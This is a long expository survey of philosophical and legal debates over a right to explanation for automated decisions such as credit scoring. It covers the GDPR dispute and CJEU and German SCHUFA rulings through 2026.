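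Kim and Routledge draw a different conclusion, based on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's work on consent in medicine. They compare asking for consent to making a promise. The company invites people to trust it about things neither side can foresee, and people can reasonably accept only if they have evidence that the company will answer for what happens. They argue that the company's readiness to explain afterwards is such evidence.

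Kim and Routledge derive two rights from it. The first is a right to a "remedial" explanation after a harm or a wrong. David and Jamie Hansson, a married couple who filed joint tax returns, both applied for the Apple Card in 2019. He received a credit limit twenty times as high as hers, although her credit score was better. Customer service blamed the algorithm, and Goldman Sachs, Apple's partner, said that it did not base decisions on gender. Without an explanation of the difference, Jamie Hansson could not tell what needed correcting or who should correct it. Kim and Routledge add that a genuine apology includes an explanation.

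The second is a right to an "updating" explanation, which people could request without having been harmed. A patient who agrees to an operation should still be able to refuse when the hospital later wants to use the removed tissue for research. Likewise, someone who has clicked on pictures of traffic lights to prove she is human may want to know whether her clicks are helping to train military drones.

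When a system adds up weighted inputs, as Ana's lender's does, Kim and Routledge would explain a person's result by listing the inputs that moved her score furthest from the average. American lenders do much the same when they choose reason codes by comparing an applicant with all the others. For simple models, the right to a remedial explanation therefore requires little that these lenders do not already do. In a neural network, the effect of each input depends on all the others, so nobody can read such a list off the model. Kim and Routledge leave the question of what a good explanation would be for neural networks to further research.

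Kim and Routledge also accept that the right to an explanation loses much of its basis where an institution does not need consent, as when a tax authority checks a claim. Their argument therefore applies better to social networks and shops, which people could in principle leave, than to the unavoidable institutions that most concern Vredenburgh. They also do not expect explanations to reform companies that profit from selling personal data and manipulating their users. At best, people would learn how far to trust those companies.

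### What those in power owe the public

Vredenburgh, like Kim and Routledge, is mainly concerned with what institutions owe the people whose cases or data they handle. Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* that those who use these systems owe explanations primarily to the political community. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return, and he thinks computer systems concentrate it. For example, the head of the company behind COMPAS could tell its engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness and so influence bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions.

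Lazar argues that the powerful must follow proper procedures and have the right to decide, as well as do good things. In a democracy, that right comes from the citizens. He argues that citizens must be able to check both the procedures and the right, and calls this the publicity requirement. To support it, he imagines a town that picks a thousand litter constables at random, in secret, and keeps no record. One of them orders a passer-by to pick up litter she did not drop. Nobody can show that the town chose him, so Lazar doubts that his order gives her any reason to obey.

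An institution that meets the requirement can show which rule it applied, what data it relied on, whether it treated like cases alike, and who authorised the decision. It should also be able to show that a trivial change in the data would not have reversed the result. It need not explain every decision, as long as it could explain any of them, if asked, in terms a reasonably competent citizen can follow. Where openness would encourage people to game the rules, it can explain its decisions in confidence to the citizens' representatives.

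In practice, Lazar's argument can lead to a different result from Vredenburgh's. Lazar might have been satisfied if a committee of the Wisconsin legislature had inspected COMPAS behind closed doors and approved it, even though Eric Loomis would still have had no basis for contesting his score at his sentencing.

Lazar's argument is also weaker for private companies. Some govern on the public's behalf, as online platforms do when they enforce copyright, and he holds these companies to much the same standards as public agencies. Others merely operate with the public's permission, and Lazar concedes that the procedural standards may not apply to them. Ana's lender is probably in this second group.

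### Whether other protections would do as well

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation. They consider a right to have a particular official decision explained, a right based on the idea that public power requires reasons everyone could accept, and a right to a general explanation of a whole system. They find each one unnecessary, impossible to satisfy, or a poor way to get what its supporters want.

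Australia's Robodebt scheme is a good case for critics of this argument. Claimants needed the agency to stop averaging incomes and cancel the false debts. An explanation would have helped only those who acted on it. A requirement to test the method against people's real fortnightly earnings before sending any notices would have protected everyone, including people too ill or frightened to argue with a government office.

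Karlan and Kugelberg also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar decisions in social and scientific policy. A central bank that raises interest rates based on an economic model may cost Ana more than her lender's refusal does, but it doesn't send her a personal explanation. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a particular decision was unjustified, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right to one.

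The point about policy does little to weaken Vredenburgh's argument, because Vredenburgh does not single out automated decisions and wants agencies to give reasons for general rules as well. It is a stronger objection to laws that give rights only to people subject to automated decisions.

The best reply to the point about rarity is that people can't know beforehand whether theirs is one of the rare cases. Legal systems let everyone appeal, even if most appeals fail, because there is no other way to reach the few that should succeed. The strength of this reply depends partly on how many wrong decisions an explanation would expose that audits, data correction and appeals would miss. It also depends on how common a wrong must be to justify imposing a duty on every institution, which counting cases can't settle.

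### Whether a system has reasons to give

Taylor, whose test for explanations was described in the first section, doubts that institutions can give people the explanations they want. Some systems are so complex that nobody may be able to say which factors made a difference to a decision. An ideal observer could work this out, but that doesn't help the actual people the explanations are meant for.

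Even an explanation that correctly names the factor behind a decision may not be enough. Suppose a bank refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long history of borrowing. The bank may use borrowing history because it shows how responsibly someone uses credit, or merely because it tends to go with being well off, which would be less fair. The applicant needs to know which reason applies, but Taylor argues that an automated system has no reasons to give, and compares asking it for them to asking a cloud why it rained. The company may have reasons, but it usually keeps them to itself. If the public could demand them, it would be scrutinising banks, hospitals and police forces far more closely than anyone ever scrutinised a bank manager. Taylor therefore proposes judging systems by their outcomes.

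Vredenburgh and Lazar can answer that they want reasons from institutions, not machines. Lazar points out that officials can state which procedure they followed, what evidence they used and who authorised the decision, without anyone looking into their private motives. Washington's officials, for example, could have said why they thought the model measured good teaching.

This works well when somebody chose the inputs for a reason, but less well when a lender gives a program a thousand inputs and keeps whatever predicts repayment. If Ana asks why her borrowing history counts, the answer may be that it improved the predictions, and nobody at the bank may know whether it did so by picking out responsible borrowers or rich ones. Vredenburgh could reply that a bank in this position should not use the input, or should first find out what it stands for. Taylor would see this requirement as the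 kind of burden that makes a right to explanation hard to defend.

Taylor admits that her alternative has a gap too. She is not sure how well information about outcomes can protect people's control over their own lives. Ana could not work out from the approval rates of different groups what to do before she applies again.

### When the criteria have to be discovered

Cordasco and Véliz, in the *Journal of Business Ethics* (2026), question whether people's interest in informed self-advocacy can support a general right to explanation. They argue that an explanation serves this interest only if it is reliable (it tracks the truth) and verifiable (others can check it). They find that both requirements conflict with accuracy in what they call open-ended environments, where decision-makers have to discover the criteria as they go.

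An official deciding a claim for a housing benefit with an income limit can point to the limit and the payslips, and anyone can check them. Choosing a new teacher is different, because no one can list what will make someone good at the job. An experienced head teacher may notice something in how a candidate listens to children that she could not prove to an outsider. If she has to ignore everything she cannot prove, she will probably choose worse. Cordasco and Véliz see the same problem in AI systems. They conclude that a general duty to give full explanations would systematically lower the quality of decisions, although legality, fairness or trust can still require them in particular cases.

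Their argument does not apply to many of the decisions Vredenburgh discusses, since tax and welfare offices mostly apply criteria that a law has fixed in advance. She also asks only for a rough description of the rules, which an institution can provide without replacing its model with a less accurate one. But because it describes a simpler model than the one that made the decision, she has to accept explanations that will sometimes be wrong about a particular case. The Washington teachers are the hardest case, because dismissal is a serious harm and nobody can fully specify good teaching in advance.

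Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, replies differently to critics who put accuracy first. In most high-stakes settings a person makes the final decision, so an accurate system improves outcomes only if that person uses it well. He cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, then could change their answers after seeing those of a system that was right 86% of the time. Their final answers were right 53.9% of the time, compared with 55.5% for people without the system, because they usually kept their own answer when the system disagreed. In a study by Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Recruiters with a system that was 85% accurate did worse than those with one that was 75% accurate, apparently because they made less effort.

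These results show that a system's accuracy can be a poor guide to the quality of the decisions people make with it, but they do not apply to a lender whose system decides alone. They also do not show that explanations would help, and Buijsman concedes that the explanations now available usually fall short of what people need to rely on a system sensibly. He proposes giving opaque systems a supporting role, so that a person can explain the decision without referring to the system. For example, if a program flags an unpaid debt and a loan officer confirms that it exists, she can give the debt as her reason.

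### What else decision-makers owe

An explanation can also give an institution more power over the person who receives it. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk imagines a child protection agency that uses a program to estimate which children are at risk and tells parents what they would have to do to keep their child, such as stop drinking, get psychiatric treatment or move house. The parents could not question the connection between these changes and the result, but with so much at stake they would have to comply. Although the explanation would let them influence the decision, it would also give the state control over how they live.

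Many different changes could reverse a decision, so someone also has to choose which ones to recommend. Pamuk argues that if the agency simply picks the smallest, it may not be giving the parents' interests due consideration, and cites Grant, Behrends and Basl (2025), who examine how algorithmic systems can fail to give people the consideration they are due.

The duty to consider a person's case is separate from the duty to explain the decision, because it concerns what a decision-maker does before deciding. Suppose Ana missed her payment because her bank made an error. A lender might look into the error carefully, reject her for other reasons and tell her nothing. It would have considered her case without explaining its decision. A lender that ignored the error could still explain its decision by sending her a precise breakdown of her score. The duties are connected, though, because a lender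 that does not know which facts affected a score cannot be sure it took the right ones into account.

Pamuk proposes, much as Lazar does, that officials should justify a system as a whole, in language the public can understand and by standards that citizens have settled through politics. Pamuk complains that Vredenburgh and Lazar neglect the question of what a good explanation is. This seems unfair to Vredenburgh, who gives a fairly specific answer, though her answer leaves most of the political choices to the institution.

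### Which disagreements evidence could settle

If audits and appeals caught every error that an explanation would catch, and explaining always made decisions worse, much of the right that Vredenburgh defends would disappear, because she makes it depend on explanations being necessary and not too burdensome. Kim and Routledge's argument would weaken in a similar way if people had some better evidence that a company deserved their trust.

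Evidence that opaque systems produce good results would hardly change Lazar's position, because his disagreement with those who would judge systems by their results is mainly about values. He thinks citizens have good reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator, so good results cannot replace an account of how the powerful decide. He does accept some use of opaque systems in medicine, where trials can test a treatment and doctors and patients want the same thing, and he accepts that a sufficiently important goal can override the demand for explanation.

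Most of the other disputes mix questions of fact with questions of value. In Washington, researchers could in principle find out how many good teachers the city dismissed by mistake, and how many it would have dismissed under a simpler measure that teachers could follow and check. If the simpler measure led to more mistakes, the city would still have to decide how many more to accept in order to be able to answer teachers like Sarah Bax.

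## The dispute over whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation

The European Union had to set out in law what companies and public bodies must tell people. Within months of the GDPR's adoption, researchers disagreed about whether it gave people a right to have an automated decision explained. Suppose Ana's lender is in the EU, uses its original formula with the postcode band, and lets its software refuse her application without any employee looking at it.

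### What the regulation requires

*Regulation (EU) 2016/679*, as the GDPR is formally called, has special rules for decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so Ana's case seems to qualify.

| Provision | When it applies | What Ana's lender must provide |
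|---|---|---|
| Articles 13(2)(f) and 14(2)(g) | When it collects her data, or within a month of getting the data from someone else | Notice of the automated decision-making, "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the significance and likely consequences for her |
| Article 15(1)(h) | Whenever she asks | The same information |
| Article 22(3) | After the decision | At least a human to intervene, a chance to give her view, and a way to contest the decision |
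| Recital 71 | After the decision | The same safeguards, plus "specific information" and an explanation of the decision |

Article 22 allows these decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on her explicit consent. The safeguards in article 22(3) apply to decisions based on a contract or consent. A law that authorises automated decisions must set its own safeguards, so those in article 22(3) do not automatically apply to a tax or benefits office acting under such a law.

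Only the recital mentions an explanation, and the Court of Justice held in 1989 that a recital may help to interpret a legal rule but cannot itself be one. So if the lender refuses to explain its decision, Ana has to show that one of the articles requires it to. She can use the recital to support her reading of an unclear article. Edwards and Veale say that lawyers still argue about how much weight recitals carry, and that practice differs between member states.

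### The first claim of a right

Two Oxford researchers, Goodman and Flaxman (2016), started the debate with a paper for a machine-learning audience, *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*. They claimed that the GDPR would "effectively create" a right to ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision about oneself. They first based this claim on recital 71, but in a later version they relied on articles 13 and 14 instead. They argued that the regulation requires companies to give meaningful information about the logic, which they can do only if a human can put the trained model into words and understand it. At a minimum, they thought, an explanation should show how the inputs relate to the prediction, so that people could find out which inputs matter most and whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan for a minority applicant.

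They wanted explanations mainly because they doubted that the regulation's rules on sensitive data could prevent discrimination. Article 22(4) restricts automated decisions based on data such as ethnic origin. If the article covers only data that directly records a person's ethnicity, Ana's lender can keep using postcodes. If it covers everything correlated with ethnicity, the lender may have to discard so much data that its predictions become useless.

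Even a lender that removed every proxy could treat a minority worse. Goodman and Flaxman simulated a cautious lender that learned from samples of 500 people, all with a 95% chance of repaying, whatever their race. It approved applicants only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for their chance of repaying was above 90%. White applicants always got loans, but non-white applicants got none when they made up less than 30% of the population, because the sample then included too few of them to estimate their chance of repaying precisely enough.

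On this reading, the lender would tell Ana how much each input counted and whether minority applicants fared worse than others. The second answer would give her the sign of discrimination she needs to bring a case. But the articles do not mention results for groups, and a lender that keeps no record of ethnicity could not easily provide them.

### What the drafting history shows

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, replied that the GDPR gives no right to an explanation of an individual decision. Part of their evidence is how lawmakers negotiated the text. The European Commission's 2012 proposal contained no such right. The European Parliament wanted to put one in the binding article that became article 22. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, preferred to put it in the non-binding preamble,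 and the final text followed the Council. Wachter and her colleagues infer that lawmakers left the right non-binding on purpose. They also think it would be unfair to fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover for breaching a duty that no article clearly states.

Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, consider this history inconclusive. Negotiators made and rejected many proposals, and may have left explanation out of article 22 because articles 12 to 15 already dealt with information. The history seems good evidence against a right to explanation in article 22, but it is much weaker evidence about articles 13 to 15, because Parliament's amendment did not concern them.

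The drafts also give reason to doubt that the recital covers an explanation of the algorithm's decision. The recital refers to an explanation of the decision reached "after such assessment". Goodman and Flaxman took this to mean the algorithm's assessment, but in Parliament's draft the same words followed a right to "human assessment". If the words kept that meaning, Ana would first have to ask for a human review, and the lender would then explain the reviewer's decision.

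### Explaining the system or the decision

Wachter and colleagues argue mainly from timing. Before a lender decides, it can explain how its system works in general, but it cannot give reasons for a decision it has not made. Articles 13 and 14 apply when the lender obtains the data, so they can require only the general account. Ana can use article 15 after the refusal, but it has the same wording as the other two articles, and the phrase "envisaged consequences" refers to the future. The German version refers to intended effects. Wachter and colleagues conclude that article 15 also requires only a general account, and call the result a "right to be informed".

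As support, they cite how countries applied the similar right in the 1995 directive. France and the United Kingdom required companies to name the factors behind a decision but not their exact weights. Germany let people ask for the main reasons for an unfavourable decision, but under a separate provision, which would have been unnecessary if the right to know the "logic" had already covered those reasons. In 2014 its Federal Court of Justice allowed the credit bureau SCHUFA to keep its formula, weights and comparison groups secret. But Austria's data protection commission once took the view that the logic included the criteria and their weights, subject to protection for trade secrets.

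If Wachter and colleagues are right, the lender would tell Ana that it uses software to score applicants on income, missed payments and postcode, and that it refuses loans to those with low scores. She would learn that her address counts, which an American lender's letter might leave out, but not that an address in band 2 would have got her the loan.

Selbst and Powles deny that explaining a system is so separate from explaining a decision. Most trained models always give the same result for the same inputs, so a complete account of the model, together with a person's data, determines her result. Wachter and colleagues accept this for simple models, like the one Ana's lender uses, if the company discloses them in full. The argument is weaker for large models, because the company would provide a summary rather than a complete account. Selbst and Powles point out that a list of the inputs that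 matter most on average would give an unusual applicant no information about her own case.

Their better argument concerns the word "meaningful", which lawmakers added to the directive's "knowledge of the logic involved". They argue that

- the information must be meaningful to the person it concerns, who presumably has no technical training,
- the test should be what the information enables her to do, and
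- at the least, she must be able to use her rights under the GDPR and human rights law, for example to contest the decision or to judge whether she has a discrimination claim.

They leave the form of the explanation open. A rule that companies must always list the principal factors in a decision, for example, could exclude a useful neural network that its developers can explain in another way. The French and Dutch versions of the GDPR support some flexibility, since they ask for "useful" information.

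Ana's lender would then have to tell her at least that her address lowered her score, and by how much. Taken literally, the test also requires the lender to tell her who lives in each postcode band or how approval rates differ between groups, because she cannot otherwise judge whether she has a discrimination claim. Selbst and Powles do not discuss whether the "logic involved" includes such figures, and it would be a stretch to read it that way.

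The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Wachter and colleagues accept that the right to contest a decision may be meaningless to someone who cannot understand the decision. They thought courts might one day derive a right to explanation from article 22(3) or, less probably, from article 15, and they urged lawmakers to add one to article 22. Selbst and Powles worried that companies would cite the title of Wachter and colleagues' paper in court to avoid giving people information. Wachter and one of the same colleagues later helped to write *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, which proposes telling people what would have changed the result.

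Selbst and Powles seem to have the better case on the text alone. A general description is hard to call meaningful if it leaves Ana unable to contest her refusal. Their reading doesn't resolve the problem of trade secrets, which recital 63 protects, although it adds that a company should not use them to refuse all information. Wachter and colleagues expected companies to withhold a good deal of information on this ground. Selbst and Powles find it odd that Wachter and colleagues give this recital so much weight after dismissing recital 71 as non-binding.

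### Decisions with a human in them

All of this may be irrelevant if a person takes part in the decision. Suppose an employee of the lender sees each refusal on a screen and clicks "confirm". Mario Martini, a German legal scholar whom Wachter and colleagues cite, thinks that article 22 does not cover software that only helps to prepare a decision. Bygrave had argued that, under the 1995 directive, a decision remains automated unless somebody actively assesses the computer's result. Parliament wanted the GDPR to cover decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, but the final text includes only "solely". Wachter and colleagues therefore feared that even nominal human involvement might be enough to avoid the rules.

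Selbst and Powles reply that such a reading would leave the provisions almost without purpose. That is a good reason to reject it for the employee who only clicks, but it does not help where staff actually review the cases, as the Dutch benefits officials did when they examined high-scoring claims by hand. Edwards and Veale expect the same difficulty in policing, criminal justice and child protection, where software usually advises a person. They think article 15 may reach beyond solely automated decisions, since it requires the information "at least in those cases", but they consider this unsettled.

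Wachter and colleagues also found the "right not to be subject to" an automated decision ambiguous. If it is a prohibition, Ana's lender must satisfy one of the three exceptions before it lets software decide. If it is only a right to object, the lender may go ahead until she objects, which she can do only if she knows that software is deciding.

### Whether an explanation is the right remedy

In *Slave to the Algorithm?*, Edwards and Veale (2017) call the search for a right to explanation in the GDPR "at best distracting". They accept that article 15 may give people something like this right. But in their view, someone harmed by a decision mostly wants a different decision, and would rather the system had been fair from the start. An applicant who is refused a loan, for example, still has no loan after receiving an accurate explanation.

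They also doubt that many people would use the right. Europeans have long been able to ask companies for their personal data, but doing so takes time and persistence, and mostly journalists and insiders do it effectively. If Ana did get an explanation, she might find nothing wrong in it, because bias may show only when someone compares many applicants. Edwards and Veale fear a "transparency fallacy", in which a right that hardly anyone can use gives the impression that the problem is solved. They compare it to online consent, where people agree to privacy policies they have not read and cannot negotiate.

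They prefer tools that do not depend on a victim acting first. Article 35 of the GDPR requires an impact assessment before processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Under that article, Ana's lender might have had to consider the effect of the postcode band before it refused anyone. Article 80 lets people authorise an organisation to complain on their behalf, and member states may let organisations bring complaints without being asked. The regulation also encourages certifying companies that comply.

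Edwards and Veale acknowledge that these tools also have weaknesses. Companies do not have to publish their impact assessments, and lawmakers moved an explicit reference to discrimination from the article on assessments to the recitals. Certifiers depend on fees from the companies they certify, and the American privacy seal TrustE had a record of overlooking serious breaches by its members.

People who want a different decision may also need an explanation to get it. Article 22 lets Ana contest the refusal, and a successful challenge could get her the loan, but she needs grounds for it. Edwards and Veale mainly warn against relying on the right to explanation and do not propose abolishing it. Their argument is strongest for discrimination, which a single applicant can rarely see.

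### The criticism that the right holds machines to a higher standard

Other critics thought the right would do too much. In January 2017, Nick Wallace of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, called it a harmful restriction on artificial intelligence. Such critics object that it favours human decisions over machine ones, duplicates existing law, and focuses on how a decision is made rather than on its outcome.

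The first objection is right about the text. If a loan officer had refused Ana because he disliked her district, she could not contest his decision under article 22. But the law could end this unequal treatment by requiring reasons from people as well, which is what Vredenburgh's argument implies. There is also some reason to start with software, since a fault in a widely used formula affects every applicant in the same way.

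The argument about duplication is weaker. Discrimination law may give a rejected applicant a legal claim without giving her the information she needs to support it, as Galina Meister found when she sued the German company that had turned her down.

Selbst and Powles's reading answers much of the critics' concern about outcomes. They judge an explanation by whether a person can use it to contest a decision or enforce some other right, so the process is there to correct bad outcomes. They also want to leave room for complex models, but they accept that companies may not use a technology that cannot provide what the law requires. The critics would still object if such a system made better decisions than the people who replaced it. Wachter and colleagues shared some of this concern, and asked lawmakers to consider the risk to innovation before requiring models that humans can interpret.

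### The regulators' guidance of 2018

The EU's national data protection authorities, meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, published draft guidance in October 2017 and a final version in February 2018. They read article 22 as a prohibition, so Ana would not have to object first. They also rejected token human involvement, such as an employee who only clicks "confirm", and required review by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

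According to Oxford Law Blogs (2018), the regulators said a company explaining the logic involved should find simple ways to tell people the rationale for a decision or the criteria behind it, but need not always disclose the full algorithm. The final version of their guidance adds that the information should be comprehensive enough for the person to understand the reasons for the decision. Ana's lender could probably keep its formula secret, but just listing three inputs would not be enough.

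The guidance did not clearly settle the dispute between Wachter and colleagues and Selbst and Powles. The regulators read article 15 as requiring general information about the processing, which they distinguished from an explanation of a particular decision. But they also wrote that people can challenge a decision only if they fully understand how it was made and on what basis. SCL's *Automated decisions based on profiling* (2018) sided with those who found a right to explanation, but argued that both sides had overlooked the company's wider duty to account for its decisions.

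The guidance did not bind the courts. The Court of Justice first ruled on article 22 in *SCHUFA* in 2023, and on the meaning of article 15(1)(h) in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in 2025.

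## What European courts and lawmakers have decided since 2023

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled the main point of that dispute in February 2025, when it held that people have a right to an explanation if software alone makes a significant decision about them. In December 2023, it had ruled on who makes the decision when a bank relies on a score that another company calculated.

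### When a bought-in score counts as the decision

Ana's lender calculates its own scores, but many companies buy theirs. Huertas, in *Revisiting the CJEU's ruling on CRA scoring and data retention*, describes SCHUFA as one of Germany's leading private credit agencies. SCHUFA uses a proprietary formula to estimate how likely people are to pay, and sells the results to lenders and to companies outside finance.

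A bank refused a loan to an applicant, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information. OQ asked SCHUFA what information it held and how it had used it. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined how it calculates scores, but it would not say which facts it had used or how much each one counted, because it regarded this as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplies information and that its customers make the decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse declined to act, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether producing a score is itself an automated decision under article 22 of the GDPR.

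The Court ruled on 7 December 2023 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. The Court was worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then not have to explain the logic to OQ, and the bank could not explain it because it does not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. The Court also read article 22 as a prohibition, as the regulators had in 2018.

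The ruling does not define "draws strongly". If Ana's lender bought its scores from a bureau and automatically refused everyone below 60, the bureau would be making the decision. If a loan officer considered the bureau's score along with nine other facts, the bureau probably would not be. Many lenders fall between these two cases, and an outsider can rarely tell where. The law firm Arthur Cox notes in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that the ruling also left open how much information article 15 requires.

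### A ten-euro phone contract

In the second case, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract that would have cost 10 euros a month, because an automated check by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the bureau to explain the logic of the check. The bureau went to court, arguing that the logic was a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It then gave her no further information, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that she had already received enough.

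What she had received was misleading. The bureau had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and had sent her a score that showed very good credit. CK sued again, and the Vienna administrative court appointed an expert to work out what the bureau owed her. The expert's list included

- her data, such as date of birth, address and sex,
- the mathematical formula,
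- the value that the formula gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value, and
- the scores that the same rule had produced for other people in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the rest.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice required less than this but more than the bureau had given. The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and the result it reached in their case. The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data, concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. It cannot meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, since few people could follow either. The system's complexity does not excuse the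 company from explaining. The American consumer bureau had taken a similar position in its 2022 circular.

The Court reasoned that the information is meant to help a person use her Article 22 rights to give her view of an automated decision and contest it, which she cannot do properly unless she understands the reasons for the decision. Selbst and Powles had made much the same argument in 2017, against Wachter and colleagues. The Court also cited recital 71 in support.

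The Court of Justice wrote that the Vienna court could find an explanation sufficient if the bureau told CK to what extent different data about her would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation. Ana's lender could give one by naming the changes in income, payments or address that would have got her the loan.

The words "actually applied" may matter most. CK's bureau had described a calculation that did not match the one that led to her being refused, and the Court held that it must explain the one actually used, including why the two results differed. Ana's lender can meet that standard by reading its formula. A lender with a boosted-tree model would have to rely on a second method's estimate of what the model did, and it is an open legal question how accurate that estimate must be.

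However, CK cannot easily tell whether an explanation is false. The Court held that she can check whether the bureau's data about her are correct, but it did not give her the expert's list of other people's scores.

### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a business secret. The Court held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or personal data about others, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see.

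If Ana's lender would not discuss its postcode bands, a judge could therefore examine them and decide whether the lender's interest in secrecy outweighs Ana's interest in understanding why it refused her the loan. Eric Loomis had no such procedure when he challenged his COMPAS scores in Wisconsin.

The procedure helps only people who are prepared to complain or sue, and it depends on a judge or official who can understand a scoring model. The Vienna court had also asked what rights a claimant has if only the judge sees the material. The Court of Justice replied that a court may allow full or partial disclosure to the claimant, but it did not say how a claimant or her lawyer can argue about evidence that the court withholds from them.

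### The German SCHUFA judgments of October 2026

On 21 October 2026 the German Federal Court of Justice had to apply both rulings. In 2014 it had let SCHUFA keep its formula and weights secret. Pfitzer (2026) describes the leading case in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*. In October 2023 SCHUFA sent a man a letter with a table of the scores it had passed to its customers over the previous year. Each score came with ratings, from "++" downwards, for types of data such as past payment problems and length of credit history. His estimated probability of paying varied between 2.13% and 22.43% across enquiries from the same bank, and the letter did not explain why.

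The regional court in Chemnitz rejected his claim for an explanation of the calculation. The appeal court in Dresden then ordered SCHUFA to tell him how it weighted the criteria that influenced his score most, and how informative the score was. SCHUFA appealed, and the Federal Court set aside this order and those in three similar cases.

SCHUFA won because the Dresden court had thought it irrelevant whether the scores had harmed the man. The Federal Court agreed that calculating a score is a decision and that SCHUFA makes it automatically. But it held that a score significantly affects someone only if another company relies mainly on it in deciding about a contract. Without such an effect, there is no automated decision under the GDPR and, on the judges' reading, no right to have the calculation explained. This may rule out explanations of the "base score", which SCHUFA says it calculates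 only for people's own information and never passes on. The appeal court must now look at each score separately.

The Federal Court made it easier for claimants to prove that a score decided the matter. The appeal court in Nuremberg had held in *Hinweisbeschluss v. 24.06.2025* (2025) that the individual must prove this, and that a bureau need not help because it cannot see into its customers' decisions either. The Federal Court expressly rejected this approach, which five other appeal courts had also taken. A claimant now has to show that SCHUFA sent a company a score and that a refusal, or some other unfavourable decision about a contract, soon followed. The court then presumes that the score was the main reason, and SCHUFA has to cast doubt on the presumption. The judges reasoned that the right would otherwise be useless, since each of the three parties has only part of the knowledge.

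The *Danfoss* ruling of 1989 also shifted the burden of proof to the party using an opaque system. But Danfoss had to prove that it did not discriminate, whereas the German presumption establishes only that the score mattered. A claimant who suspects that SCHUFA lowered her score because of her sex or address gets an explanation through the presumption, but she still has to make her case for discrimination.

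Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, based on the four written judgments, that SCHUFA also cannot refuse to explain its scores merely by calling its method a business secret. When a score decided the matter, SCHUFA must explain the criteria it used to rate each type of data and how it weighted the types against each other. According to Pfitzer, it must also address obvious questions, such as why scores differ widely.

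In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("transparency only once it hurts"), the lawyer Hubrig (2026) welcomes the presumption but criticises the rest. On this reading, someone who wants to know, before looking for a flat, how SCHUFA weighs her data has to wait until a landlord turns her down. Hubrig thinks this reduces a right to control one's own data to a tool for limiting damage afterwards.

The criticism is fair if explanations are meant to let people plan, one of the three abilities Vredenburgh wants to protect. It is weaker if they are meant to let people contest decisions, because there is nothing to contest before a refusal. The words "at least in those cases" in article 15 are compatible with both views.

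SCHUFA has been moving since spring 2026 to a new score based on twelve criteria that it presents as transparent. A new section 37a of Germany's data protection act took effect on 20 November. The consumer federation vzbv, in *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), describes the section as the first comprehensive legal basis for scoring in Germany and says it sets more specific transparency requirements.

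### How much detail a refused applicant can demand

Taken together, the rulings give Ana a fairly clear answer to some requests and hardly any answer to others.

| What Ana asks for | Where the rulings leave her |
|---|---|
| Which of her data the lender used | She is entitled to this, so she would learn that her address counted |
| What would have changed the result | The Court of Justice thinks this may be a sufficient explanation |
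| How heavily each type of data counted | She is entitled to this, according to the German court |
| The formula | A complex formula is not a sufficient explanation, and the lender need not add one |
| How well the score predicts repayment | The GDPR gives no right to this, according to the German court |
| Other applicants' scores | The lender need not give them to her directly; a court or authority would have to see them first |

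The second and third rows can diverge. Ana's lender might tell her that it used her income, payments and address, and that with a clean payment record she would have got the loan. This would be true and would arguably follow the Court of Justice's suggestion, but it would not tell her that a different address would also have got her the loan. She would learn this if the lender had to describe the effect of changing each piece of data it used, but might not if the lender could choose a single change to describe. The judgment refers to variation in "the personal data taken into account", which favours the first reading but does not quite require it.

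The German standard leaves a different gap. SCHUFA groups its data, and Rijo lists date of birth, gender and the number of addresses a person has used in business as part of SCHUFA's "general data". A weight for the whole group would not show whether gender affected the score. The duty to explain how SCHUFA rated each group may fill this gap, depending on how broadly the Dresden court interprets it.

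Lower courts have sometimes required more. In *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025), the regional court in Bayreuth ordered a credit bureau to explain which inputs affected a woman's score, how, and with what weight. It rejected trade secrecy as a reason to refuse and awarded her 3,000 euros in damages, reasoning that opaque automated processing can cause a harmful feeling of powerlessness. The German Federal Court found even the Dresden court's wording too vague to enforce, because it referred to the criteria that influence a score "most" and to the score's "informative value". Claimants therefore have to specify quite precisely what they want to know, even though they cannot see how the system works.

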